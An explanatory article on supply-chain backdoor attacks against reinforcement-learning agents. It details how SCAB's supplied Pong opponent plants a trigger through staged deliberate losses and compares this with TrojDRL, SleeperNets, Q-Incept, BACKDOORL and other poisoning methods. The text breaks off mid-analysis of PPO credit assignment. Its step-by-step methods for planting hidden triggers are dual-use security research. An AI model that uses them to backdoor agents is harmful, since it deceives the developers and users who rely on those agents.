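# Supply-chain backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents

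## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent, and which parts of its training come from outside?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the program learns in training and shows only when a particular signal is present. The person who planted it can trigger it at will, while the program looks normal to everyone else. A supply-chain backdoor enters through a part of the training that the developer got from someone else, such as a simulator, a software library or a ready-made opponent. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that the opponent alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attack, SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor), uses only moves that any honest player could make.

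### Learning to play Pong

Most of this explanation uses the Atari game Pong, which is simple, with two paddles and one ball. An agent is trained to play it by repeating a loop. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the game's current situation (its state) and picks an action. The game then advances, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. In a common two-player version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the observation is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, and there are six possible actions, including doing nothing (a "no-op"). A player who scores a point receives a reward of +1, and the other player receives −1. A game runs until one side has 21 points. Here, an episode is one game. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so an agent that wins 21 to 3 has a return of 18.

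The rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes is its policy, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The difficulty is that rewards come late: a well-placed shot pays off only when the ball gets past the other paddle, many steps afterwards. To judge a single move, learning algorithms therefore add up everything that follows it, with less weight on what lies further off. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this discounted return from time $t$ as

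$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point fifteen steps away counts for 0.86 of a point now, and the agent in effect looks ahead about a hundred steps. The action-value, or Q-value, is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

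$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a\,\right]$$

Anything that reliably follows an action, even dozens of steps later, affects that action's Q-value. Most of what an attacker can do to a learning agent depends on this.

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) put a learning agent on each Pong paddle and logged the Q-values during play. When the ball flew towards a player, that player's values dropped and the opponent's rose, because even a well-trained agent sometimes missed. Serving raised the server's values slightly, and the agents learned to serve fast. The researchers then changed the reward so that both players lost a point whenever the ball went out. Agents of the same design learned to keep the rally going and delayed serving, since a new rally could only lose them points.

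Two learning algorithms recur in the experiments on backdoors. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action and, apart from some random exploration, chooses the action with the highest estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than the agent's average for that state. Either algorithm can use different kinds of network. A convolutional network (CNN), a standard design for images, responds only to the frames it receives at each step, whereas a long short-term memory network (LSTM) also keeps an internal record from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues gave both kinds the ten latest frames, so even their CNN had some recent history.

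### The opponent as part of the environment

Two-player settings need a slightly more general model, called a Markov game. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as several agents sharing one environment, where each agent's reward depends on the state and on all the agents' actions. We call the agent in training the victim, because an attacker wants to plant the backdoor in it. If the victim takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$ in state $s$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ is $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ and the victim's reward is $R(s,a,b)$. The game is zero-sum if the two players' rewards always cancel out. Pong is almost zero-sum, but in the Farama version the rewards don't cancel out when a player loses a point for delaying the serve by more than two seconds.

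Now suppose that the opponent follows a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{opp}}(b \mid s)$. Averaging over its moves gives

$$\tilde T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi^{\text{opp}}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad \tilde R(s,a) = \sum_b \pi^{\text{opp}}(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b)$$

and $b$ has dropped out. What remains is an ordinary one-player problem. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts it the same way: when the other agents' policies stay put, they are in effect part of the environment. One-player learning methods then suffice, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out. Single-player Pong is the literal case. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page for that version, the computer runs the left paddle, and nothing in the learning algorithm separates the computer's play from the physics of the ball.

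So whoever supplies $\pi^{\text{opp}}$ supplies part of the victim's $\tilde T$ and part of its $\tilde R$, without changing the game's code. The victim's Q-values are averages over that opponent's behavior. If the opponent starts playing badly whenever the victim makes a certain move, that move gets a high Q-value, which is accurate given the training data.

The averaging assumes that the opponent's move depends only on the current state. If the opponent also remembers earlier steps, such as what the victim did ten steps ago, part of the situation is hidden from the victim, and a victim with its own memory is better placed to pick up the pattern. If the opponent learns during the same run, $\tilde T$ changes as the opponent improves, and the victim has to keep adapting. This doesn't happen in SCAB, where the opponent's components stay frozen while the victim trains.

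The opponent's habits matter more in some games than in others. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that modelling the opponent brought little improvement in Pong, which suggests that a player can do well by watching the ball and mostly ignoring the other paddle. In Boxing, another Atari game in the SCAB experiments, success depends heavily on what the other player does. Although Pong is easy to explain, it is therefore a rather unfavourable game for an attacker who can act only through the opponent.

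### Two conditions for a backdoor

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy $\pi^{\text{bd}}$ by two conditions:

$$\pi^{\text{bd}}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{\text{cl}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{\text{bd}}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{\text{tar}}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary observation and $f_\delta(x)$ is the same observation with the trigger $\delta$ added. The clean policy $\pi^{\text{cl}}$ is what training would have produced without the attack, and $\pi^{\text{tar}}$ is the behaviour the attacker chose. Without the first condition, the developer would notice that the agent performs poorly and discard it. The attacker needs the second condition to gain anything from the backdoor.

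The trigger can be instant, like a small patch of pixels in the corner of the screen, or a sequence spread over several steps. SCAB uses a sequence. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still for four steps, and the backdoored agent stands still for the next four while the ball keeps moving, before normal play resumes. The target behaviour does not have to make the agent lose, since an attacker might prefer one specific action. Yu and colleagues' definition allows for this by leaving the target open. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a narrower definition, with one policy that plays to win and another, after the trigger, that makes the agent lose.

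"Approximately equal" needs a measure before anyone can test it. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give one for each condition. For attack success they take the victim's behaviour in triggered states and measure how far it departs from a fixed target action $a^+$. For stealth they compare values in the untampered task,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

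where $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under the clean policy, and $\pi^+$ is the policy that came out of the tampered training. This is looser than Yu and colleagues' first condition. An agent that plays in a different style but scores equally well counts as stealthy on this measure, though its action probabilities may differ a good deal from a clean agent's.

Rathbun and colleagues also require that triggered states never occur in the normal task. A mark painted onto the screen can meet that requirement, but a trigger made of legal moves cannot, because an honest opponent may leave its paddle still for four steps and accidentally set off the backdoor.

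In ordinary poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training so that the agent does worse overall. Liu and colleagues note that this damage is often evident at once, whereas a backdoor is nearly undetectable until someone activates it. Researchers also use "poisoning" for any tampering with training data, including tampering that plants a backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues, for example, call the share of states that carry their trigger the poisoning rate.

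An adversarial policy, a term from the title of a 2019 paper by Adam Gleave and colleagues, is an opponent trained to exploit a finished agent. The attacker trains it against the agent until it finds play that the agent handles badly, without tampering with the agent's own training. To a spectator this can look just like a backdoor, because the opponent does something odd but legal and a competent player fails. But the attacker has to find a flaw that training happened to leave, and another agent may not share it. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and the response before the victim's training begins, and can pass the trigger on to any other player who wants to beat that victim.

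### What a developer takes from others

A developer training a Pong agent writes very little of the system from scratch. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a common interface through which agents and environments exchange data. It lists compatible tools, including five libraries of learning algorithms, collections of robotics tasks and Atari games, and a repository of recorded play for training without a live environment. *PettingZoo* (2020) extends this approach to games with several agents. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron et al., 2025) notes that developers make few changes to such parts because even minor ones can noticeably harm performance. The paper dates an infection to when the bad component enters the project, although the backdoor may form only later, during training.

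Pre-trained weights are the numbers inside a network that someone else has already trained. A developer who downloads them to save time starts the training loop with whatever behaviour they encode, including any backdoor. Vyas and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter a clean model after its training and upload it again under a deceptively similar name.

Experience buffers hold the record of play from which the agent learns. DQN uses a replay buffer, which stores past steps, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. PPO uses a rollout buffer, which holds recent play. A corrupt buffer can rewrite any of these entries before the learning algorithm reads them. Because it holds whole stretches of play, its changes to one step can depend on what happened later. Buffers usually come as part of a training library, and Vyas and colleagues remark that users treat them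 as black boxes. If a developer suspects a bad model and retrains it from scratch with the same library, the same buffer will corrupt the new model's training data.

Wrappers are small programs that sit between the agent and the environment and process what passes in either direction. *SINERGYM* (2024), a testbed for energy control in buildings, includes wrappers that rescale observations, stack several of them, convert actions to a different format and keep logs. Users can nest one wrapper inside another. In the Pong project, a wrapper might combine the ten latest frames into one input. Its position lets a wrapper read and alter the observation, the action and the reward. A wrapper can also affect the length of an episode. For example, Gymnasium by default applies one that cuts episodes off after a set number of steps.

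Simulators compute what happens next, so a malicious one can change the transition $T$ and the observation that the agent receives. It can also change the reward if the developer downloads a complete Gymnasium environment, which returns the observation and the reward together. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the physics engines MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, while the developer's own code computes the reward. They designed their attack, Daze, for this second case, in which the simulator can neither read nor change the reward.

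Opponents and teammates are the outside components with the least control over training. A supplied agent receives its own observations and returns one legal action per step. It cannot edit the victim's observations, rewards or network, so it influences the victim only through $\pi^{\text{opp}}$ in the formulas above. A teammate's mistakes can directly lower the victim's reward. In the cooperative Pong of Tampuu and colleagues, for example, both players lose a point when either one misses the ball.

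Nobody seems to have counted how many developers train against downloaded agents. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a sign of how much the field relies on outside parts. That total includes models of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with games or control, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

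## What must the attacker be able to see and change?

The first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning required far more control than an opponent has. The attacker changed the victim's training data directly, and in some attacks ran the whole training. These attacks are easier to compare if we separate what the attacker can read from what the attacker can write. In Pong, an attacker who sees the victim's reward after each step has read access to it, and one who can change a 0 to a +1 also has write access. The same distinction applies to the victim's observations, actions and policy weights.

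Someone has to implant the backdoor during training, and someone, perhaps a different person, has to show the agent the trigger after deployment. An attack may need broad access to implant the backdoor but very little to show the trigger.

### Attacks on the training data

Backdoors came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where an attacker stamps a mark on some training pictures and gives them a false label. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward instead. The attacker stamps a patch of 3 by 3 pixels onto the corner of the latest frame, then sets the reward to +1 if the victim picks the target action and −1 if it picks any other. The penalty matters because if every action earned a high reward after the patch, the victim would learn that the patch marks a good situation, without learning to prefer one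 action.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The stronger one provides training as a service and can also overwrite the victim's actions, which guarantees that the victim experiences the target action. The weaker one supplies a tampered environment and can change only observations and rewards, so it has to wait for the victim to try the target action. The team tested the attacks on six Atari games, including Pong, and found that altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) could be enough.

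Even the weaker attacker reads and writes both the observation and the reward. The attacker also needs write access again after deployment to put the patch into the image that the victim receives.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) call this an inner-loop attack in *SleeperNets*. The attacker intervenes while the game is running and must decide at each step whether to tamper, without knowing how the episode will end. They propose an outer-loop attack, in which the attacker waits until the episode is over, looks through the record and alters parts of it before the learning algorithm uses it. The outer-loop attacker therefore knows more when choosing what to change. Both attacks assume that the attacker has already broken into the machine on which the victim trains.

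That knowledge helps because a fixed bonus can be too small. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a tiny game. From the start, an ordinary action $a$ leads to a state that pays 1 on every later step, while the target action $a^+$ ends the game with nothing. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to the starting state and pays 1 for $a^+$ and 0 for $a$, which is as much as the game's normal range of rewards allows. The values of the two actions are then

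$$Q(\delta(\text{start}), a^+) = 1, \qquad Q(\delta(\text{start}), a) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 1 against 99, so a victim that learns well will ignore the trigger. Forcing the victim to take the target action more often doesn't help, because repetition doesn't increase the action's value.

In SleeperNets, the attacker solves this by making the reward on a triggered step depend on what comes next:

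$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $V(s')$ is the value of the following state. Subtracting $V(s')$ cancels all later consequences of the choice. In the tiny game, the ordinary action now earns −99 immediately and 99 later, so its total return is 0, compared with 1 for the target action. A further correction, on the step before the trigger, keeps the tampering from changing the value of ordinary states. The attacker can't know $V$ exactly, so they estimate it from the completed episode. Rathbun and colleagues report that SleeperNets works with triggers in less than 0.05% of the training data.

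However, a reward of −99 stands out in a game whose rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which would erase most of it, and a simple check for impossible values would expose the attack. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where the normal range is also 0 to 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5.

Q-Incept, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues designed in response, keeps every reward within the normal range and changes the recorded actions instead. The attacker trains a separate estimate of the Q-values to pick steps that led to a high return, then adds the trigger to the stored observations and replaces the stored actions with the target action. A Pong agent that moved up and scored would then learn from a record in which it saw the trigger, stood still and scored. The attack reached a success rate of 100%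 in several environments.

The tampering became harder to spot from TrojDRL to Q-Incept, but the attacker needed no less access. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on simulators that outer-loop attacks often need malware with direct access to the memory of the victim's machine.

### Triggers made of moves

A mark in the observation is also hard to deliver once the agent is in use. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker can drive past a self-driving car's camera but can't make a landmark disappear from the picture. They therefore used the opponent's behaviour as the trigger. In their main experiments, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. The victims were simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that raced to a finish line, blocked a runner or wrestled.

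To build such a victim, the attacker first trains a policy to lose as fast as possible, because the victim's LSTM retains the trigger only for a limited time. The attacker then writes a program that plays to win until the opponent shows the trigger, and plays to lose from then on. Anyone who read this program would notice the switch, so the attacker records many of its games and trains an LSTM to copy its actions (imitation learning). The resulting network looks ordinary but has both behaviours in its weights.

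This attacker needs full control of training, because they train the victim's policy themselves and supply it finished. Wang and colleagues assume that the user either outsourced the training or downloaded the policy. After deployment, the attacker only needs to be a player in the victim's game.

They summarize the damage as a drop of "17% to 37%" in the victim's winning rate. These are percentage points:

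| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Drop in points | Drop relative to earlier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 26.1 | 52% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 37.2 | 79% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 32.9 | 66% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 17.2 | 61% |

The trigger cut the victims' wins by more than half in every game. The largest drop, in the humanoid race, is less impressive than it looks because the victim mostly tied instead of losing. Its ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%, while its defeats fell from 52.2% to 20.8%.

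Later attacks on teams followed the same pattern. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a backdoor in one member of a team in the strategy game StarCraft. An enemy unit activates it by moving west, east, west and east again at set distances from the backdoored agent. For a limited time afterwards, that agent acts to make its whole team fail. The attack succeeded in 91.6% of cases and changed the team's normal performance by only 3.7%. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, extended the method to more learning algorithms and a second environment, a pursuit game.

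Anyone who controls an enemy unit can show this trigger, but implanting the backdoor requires much more access. The attacker starts from a trained team, freezes all but one agent and retrains that agent with altered observations and rewards. In the 2024 version, the attacker inverts the reward for a while after the trigger, which rewards the agent for bad moves. The agent also gets a bonus for moves that change what its teammates do next. To calculate the bonus, the attacker runs one step normally, rolls the simulator back, runs the step again with a harmful action and compares the teammates' reactions. In BLAST, Fang and colleagues replaced the inverted reward with one for steering the teammates towards situations in which the team had earlier done badly. An attacker who can rewind the simulator has more control over training than the weaker attacker in TrojDRL, who could only tamper with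 observations and rewards.

A trigger made of moves reduces the access an attacker needs after deployment, but doesn't by itself reduce the access needed to implant the backdoor.

### SCAB's threat model

Liu and colleagues give SCAB's supplied agent only the access of an honest player, in training and after deployment. It doesn't receive the victim's rewards or observations, though in Pong both players see much the same screen. It has to infer the victim's moves from what it sees, such as the motion of the other paddle. The attacker doesn't know whether the victim uses DQN or PPO, or a CNN or an LSTM. The supplied agent rewards the victim by losing on purpose after the victim performs the backdoor action. Once the victim is deployed, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it.

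The table below compares this access with what the other attacks, including Daze, which uses a malicious simulator, require. The middle columns describe access during training.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Victim's observations | Victim's rewards | Victim's actions or policy | Trigger after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weaker attacker | Supplies the environment | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads actions | Mark in the observation |
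| TrojDRL, stronger attacker | Runs the training | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Overwrites actions | Mark in the observation |
| SleeperNets | Inside the training machine | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads actions | Mark in the observation |
| Q-Incept | Inside the training machine | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Rewrites stored actions | Mark in the observation |
| BACKDOORL | Runs the training | Full control | Full control | Builds the policy | Opponent's moves |
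| BLAST | Retrains one team member | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Retrains the policy | Enemy unit's moves |
| Daze | Supplies the simulator | Reads and writes | None | Replaces some actions before they take effect | Mark in the observation |
| SCAB | Supplies an opponent or teammate | None | None | None, infers actions from its own view | Another player's moves |

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker with the access assumed in earlier work would not need a backdoor. This is overstated for outsourced training, because a contractor with full control still has to deliver an agent that passes the client's tests, and a backdoor lets the contractor harm the client afterwards. The argument is more convincing for attacks that need malware on the developer's machine, since an intruder there could often steal or sabotage the finished agent more directly.

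### What SCAB still assumes

The attacker needs little access during the victim's training but has to prepare a good deal. Before releasing the agent, the attacker trains one policy to play well, another to lose quickly and, using 100,000 examples per game, a network that recognizes the victim's moves. All this requires a copy of the game. Anyone can download an Atari game, but a developer's private driving simulator or trading system would probably be harder to get.

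The attacker must also know roughly what the victim is trying to achieve. The supplied agent adds up its own losses to measure how much reward it has given the victim. This works in Pong because the game is almost zero-sum. If the developer also gave the victim a small penalty for every paddle movement, the supplied agent's losses would no longer show exactly what the victim had gained. The supplied agent also needs some way to receive its own reward during the victim's training, whereas an ordinary trained policy needs only observations to play.

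The developer also has to train the victim against the supplied agent long enough for the victim to learn the backdoor. The attacker can't control how many games the two play or who else the victim trains against. A developer might use the supplied agent for a brief warm-up and then train the victim mainly against copies of itself. Liu and colleagues report that victims with several different training opponents remained vulnerable, so the supplied agent need not be the only opponent, but it still has to be one of them for much of the training.

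The form of the supplied agent matters more to the claim that the attack needs little access. SCAB's agent switches between playing normally, showing the trigger, watching the victim's response and losing on purpose. It also keeps a running total of its rewards. Liu and colleagues concede that these features go slightly beyond what a strict neural network can do, so the attacker has to supply a program along with the network's weights. Wang and colleagues assumed in 2021 that users could spot a malicious policy by its unusual program structure, so they removed the explicit switch from BACKDOORL. By that standard, a careful reader of SCAB's code would notice that the agent is malicious.

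If the developer runs the supplied program with ordinary permissions, it may also be able to read files or tamper with the training process, and the attacker could then use a more powerful method such as Q-Incept. The restriction to legal moves matters when the developer isolates the supplied agent, for instance by running it on a separate machine that exchanges only observations, rewards and actions with the game. Isolation would block malware but not SCAB, which needs only that exchange.

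Finally, the victim has to encounter someone who knows the trigger after deployment. That's easy in a public online game and plausible on a road or a trading exchange, where strangers' actions become part of what an agent observes. An agent that controls one building's heating may never encounter another player. The victim also has to be able to see the other player's moves.

### How realistic is the threat?

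Liu and colleagues support their claim of realism by stating that security audits show more than 40% of externally sourced models contain exploitable vulnerabilities. They cite a 2023 study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Kathikar, Nair and colleagues collected about 110,000 models for *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*. They looked for weaknesses in source code and did not test what the models had learned. Because Hugging Face doesn't provide the code behind its models, they ran three scanning programs on 29,168 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only about 9% of the models had a description that mentioned a GitHub repository.

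The scanners produced 5.9 million warnings, about 83% of them low severity. Nearly 99% came from forks, which are users' copies of existing repositories and can repeat the same flaw many times. According to Indiana University's account of the research, forks often kept flaws that the original repository had since fixed. The most common warning concerned pickle, a Python file format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads a file.

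The slides from the team's talk give warning counts by severity and type but no percentage of vulnerable models, so they do not show where the 40% figure comes from. Scans of this kind reveal little about backdoors in learned behaviour, because an agent can learn to lose on purpose even if its code is secure, and warnings about its code do not mean it has learned anything harmful.

The study is more useful as evidence that thousands of ready-made agents were available for download by 2023. Kathikar and colleagues collected 11,009 models in the category for reinforcement learning and robotics, about a tenth of their total.

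Attacks on the wider software supply chain are well documented, and Vyas and colleagues name three precedents. In the torchtriton case, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, under the same name as a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Installers gave the public version precedence, so they fetched the malicious package. AIJacking was a weakness in how Hugging Face handled renamed projects, which could let an attacker take over an old name that other people's code still used. CVE-2024-3094 was a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers.

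Hugging Face has also hosted malicious models. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform* (2024), a researcher at the security company JFrog found about 100 of them. Another company, Lasso Security, had reported flaws in almost 1,700 access tokens on Hugging Face and GitHub. These tokens work much like passwords, so an attacker who steals one may be able to change files under a trusted name.

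These three cases make it plausible that a developer could download a harmful component, but they involve delivering and running code, and none depends on what a model learned. They support SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which need software inside the training machine, at least as much as they support SCAB. Vyas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, unlike these general software weaknesses, backdoors in reinforcement-learning components remained unexplored. The argument that someone would use a supplied opponent this way relies on analogy and laboratory experiments.

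### Why not just beat a clean agent?

An attacker may be able to defeat someone else's agent without a backdoor, by using an adversarial policy. In 2022, a team that included Adam Gleave used one to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best human players.

An adversarial policy, however, has to be trained against a finished target. If the developer keeps the agent private until a tournament begins, the attacker can't play the many games this training takes. With SCAB, the attacker already knows the trigger when the victim first appears in public. Some attackers also want to control the victim's response. A player who only wants to win may not care how the other side fails, but someone trading against an automated system might want it to buy at one particular moment.

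This advantage is smaller in SCAB's most effective form. Liu and colleagues give the later opponent an extra network that predicts when showing the trigger will have the most effect. They train it for 100,000 time steps in each game, using the results of play against a backdoored agent. An attacker without access to the real victim would have to train against a stand-in, which might react differently. Showing the trigger at random moments avoids this problem but wastes some of the triggers.

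Liu and colleagues compared SCAB with two other backdoors, TrojDRL and BACKDOORL. A harder test would compare it with an adversarial policy that had the same amount of practice against a clean agent. If the adversarial policy did as much damage, an attacker who only wanted to win would have little reason to go through the supply chain.

An ordinary weakness can also be mistaken for a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues guarded against this by requiring that a clean agent perform about equally well with and without the trigger. This check is especially important when the trigger is made of moves. For example, a clean agent might play badly against a motionless opponent simply because it rarely met one in training.

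## How can a supplied opponent implant a backdoor using only legal moves?

An opponent in Pong can't write a reward into the victim's training data, but it can legally give the victim a point by letting the ball through. SCAB uses this to implant a backdoor. The supplied agent shows the trigger, and if the victim responds with the backdoor action, the supplied agent loses some points on purpose. Otherwise, the supplied agent goes back to playing to win. Over many repetitions, the victim learns that the backdoor action earns points only after the trigger.

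### What the supplied agent contains

Most of the time, the supplied agent follows a normal policy that plays to win. The developer wants a competent training partner, and the attacker needs one too, because a deliberate concession is valuable to the victim only if the opponent otherwise concedes little.

The supplied opponent uses a separate policy to lose, because an agent that simply stands still can delay its own defeat. A motionless paddle sometimes blocks the ball by accident, and in Wang and colleagues' BACKDOORL, an "ant" that stood still on the race track got in its rival's way. They instead trained a policy to minimize its normal reward and added a constant penalty for every time step, so that it would lose sooner. It lost in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. They then copied this behaviour into the victim, whereas in SCAB the losing policy stays inside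 the supplied agent, and its losses reward the victim.

Wang and colleagues trained their losing policy against one fixed opponent. SCAB's attacker doesn't know how the victim will play, and early in training it will play very badly. Liu and colleagues therefore want a policy that loses quickly from any position and against any opponent, and they set this up as a max-min problem. With $R$ as the victim's reward, $a_t$ as its action and $b_t$ as the supplied agent's action, the objective has this form:

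$$\pi^{\text{lose}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi^{\text{vic}}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\,\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi^{\text{vic}},\; b_t \sim \pi$$

The inner part searches for the victim policy $\pi^{\text{vic}}$ that would gain the fewest points from a given way of losing. The outer part then picks the way of losing that gives the victim the most points in that worst case. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes early points count for more than late ones, so the best solution also loses fast. To cover any position, the same losing policy has to do well from every starting state $s_0$.

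How easily an opponent can lose on purpose depends on the game. In Surround, an Atari game in which both players leave a trail of walls, a player who hits a wall loses a point and the other player gains one, according to the Farama Foundation's rules. The losing policy only has to steer into the nearest wall, and the victim can do little to prevent it. In Pong, the victim has to hit the ball back before the supplied agent can miss it, so a victim that can't yet return the ball may score no points even against an opponent that is trying to lose.

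An opponent can also lose points without rewarding the victim. In the Farama Foundation's version of Pong, a player who serves late loses a point, but the other player gains nothing. A policy trained only to reduce its own score could learn to stall at the serve, which would teach the victim nothing. The objective above avoids this because it includes the victim's reward.

Finally, the supplied agent has to determine whether the victim complied, so the attacker trains a detector, a network that infers the victim's last action from the supplied agent's observations. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of more than 99.5%. If errors on successive moves are independent, the detector identifies all the moves in a four-move response correctly about 98% of the time.

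### From trigger to concession

The supplied agent switches between four states. In the normal state, it plays to win. Occasionally it enters the trigger state and makes the trigger moves, which in Pong means keeping its paddle still for four steps. It then watches the victim for as many steps as the backdoor action lasts, while the detector labels each of the victim's moves. If the labels match the backdoor action, the supplied agent concedes by handing control to the losing policy. Otherwise, it returns to normal play.

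The trigger injection probability (TIP) sets how often the supplied agent leaves normal play to show the trigger. A higher TIP gives the victim more chances to discover that the response earns a reward, but it leaves less of the victim's training for the ordinary game, so its clean performance may suffer.

The supplied agent adds up its losses while it concedes, and plays to win again once they reach a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the victim gains less from the concession than it gives up by carrying out the backdoor action. A high threshold reinforces the backdoor more strongly, but the victim then spends more time against an opponent that isn't trying.

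Both settings have a larger effect as the victim learns to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supplied agent shows the trigger ten times per game and concedes two points each time the victim complies. A beginner that complies once in 81 tries gains about a quarter of a point per game, while a victim that always complies gains 20 points in a game that ends at 21. The developer would see the victim's results against this opponent improve sharply and could easily mistake that for ordinary progress.

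### Why the victim learns to comply

For the backdoor to take hold, the backdoor action has to have the highest Q-value after the trigger, and only then. If $a^+$ is the backdoor action, $s^{\text{trig}}$ a situation just after the trigger and $s$ an ordinary one, the attacker wants

$$Q(s^{\text{trig}}, a^+) > Q(s^{\text{trig}}, a) \quad \text{for every other } a, \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(s, a^+) < \max_a Q(s, a)$$

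The second condition is usually met without extra effort. In Pong, for example, standing still for four steps is a poor way to play, and the supplied agent doesn't reward it without the trigger. The first condition is met only if the concession is worth more than the reward lost by taking the backdoor action.

Here is an invented example. Standing still for four steps costs the victim 0.5 points on average, because it sometimes misses a ball it would otherwise have reached. If it complies, the supplied agent concedes 2 points, which arrive 30 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those points are worth

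$$2 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 1.48$$

at the moment of the decision. Complying therefore brings a net gain of about 0.98 points, while ignoring the trigger brings 0. The gain disappears only when the delay $d$ is so long that the concession is worth no more than the cost:

$$2 \times 0.99^{d} = 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \frac{\ln 0.25}{\ln 0.99} \approx 138$$

So the agent benefits from complying for delays of up to about 138 steps. The detector's mistakes have little effect, because even if 2% of compliant responses go unrewarded, the average reward only falls from 1.48 to 1.45.

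A discount factor of 0.99 is realistic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, used it for Atari games, and *Relative Value Learning* (2026) still used it to test a PPO variant on 49 of them. A lower discount factor would give the attacker less time. At 0.96, the concession in the example is worth 0.59, and complying is no longer worthwhile after 34 steps.

The victim does score two points more when it complies, and nobody has falsified anything. The mistake is relying on the resulting Q-values against other opponents, who won't reward compliance. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the victim uses DQN or PPO, since both favour actions that lead to higher returns.

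The two algorithms learn the full value of the concession gradually, but in different ways. DQN updates its estimate for each action using the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. A late reward therefore first raises the estimated value of the step just before it, then the step before that, and so on over many updates.

PPO is usually paired with a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for the long delay between an action and its reward. A value network predicts the return from each state. At each step, the algorithm computes how much better or worse things went than the network predicted:

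$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then judges an action by adding up this surprise and all later ones, with smaller weights for those further away:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

PPO makes an action more likely if this sum is positive and less likely if negative. Both PPO papers above use $\lambda = 0.95$ for Atari games, so the weight is multiplied by 0.9405 at each step and falls to about 0.16 after 30 steps.

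In the invented example, suppose the value network already predicts the points lost by standing still but not the concession. When the two points arrive, none of that gain was predicted, and the algorithm credits the earlier response with only 2 × 0.16, or about 0.32 points. That is less than the 0.5 points lost, so PPO would at first discourage the response.

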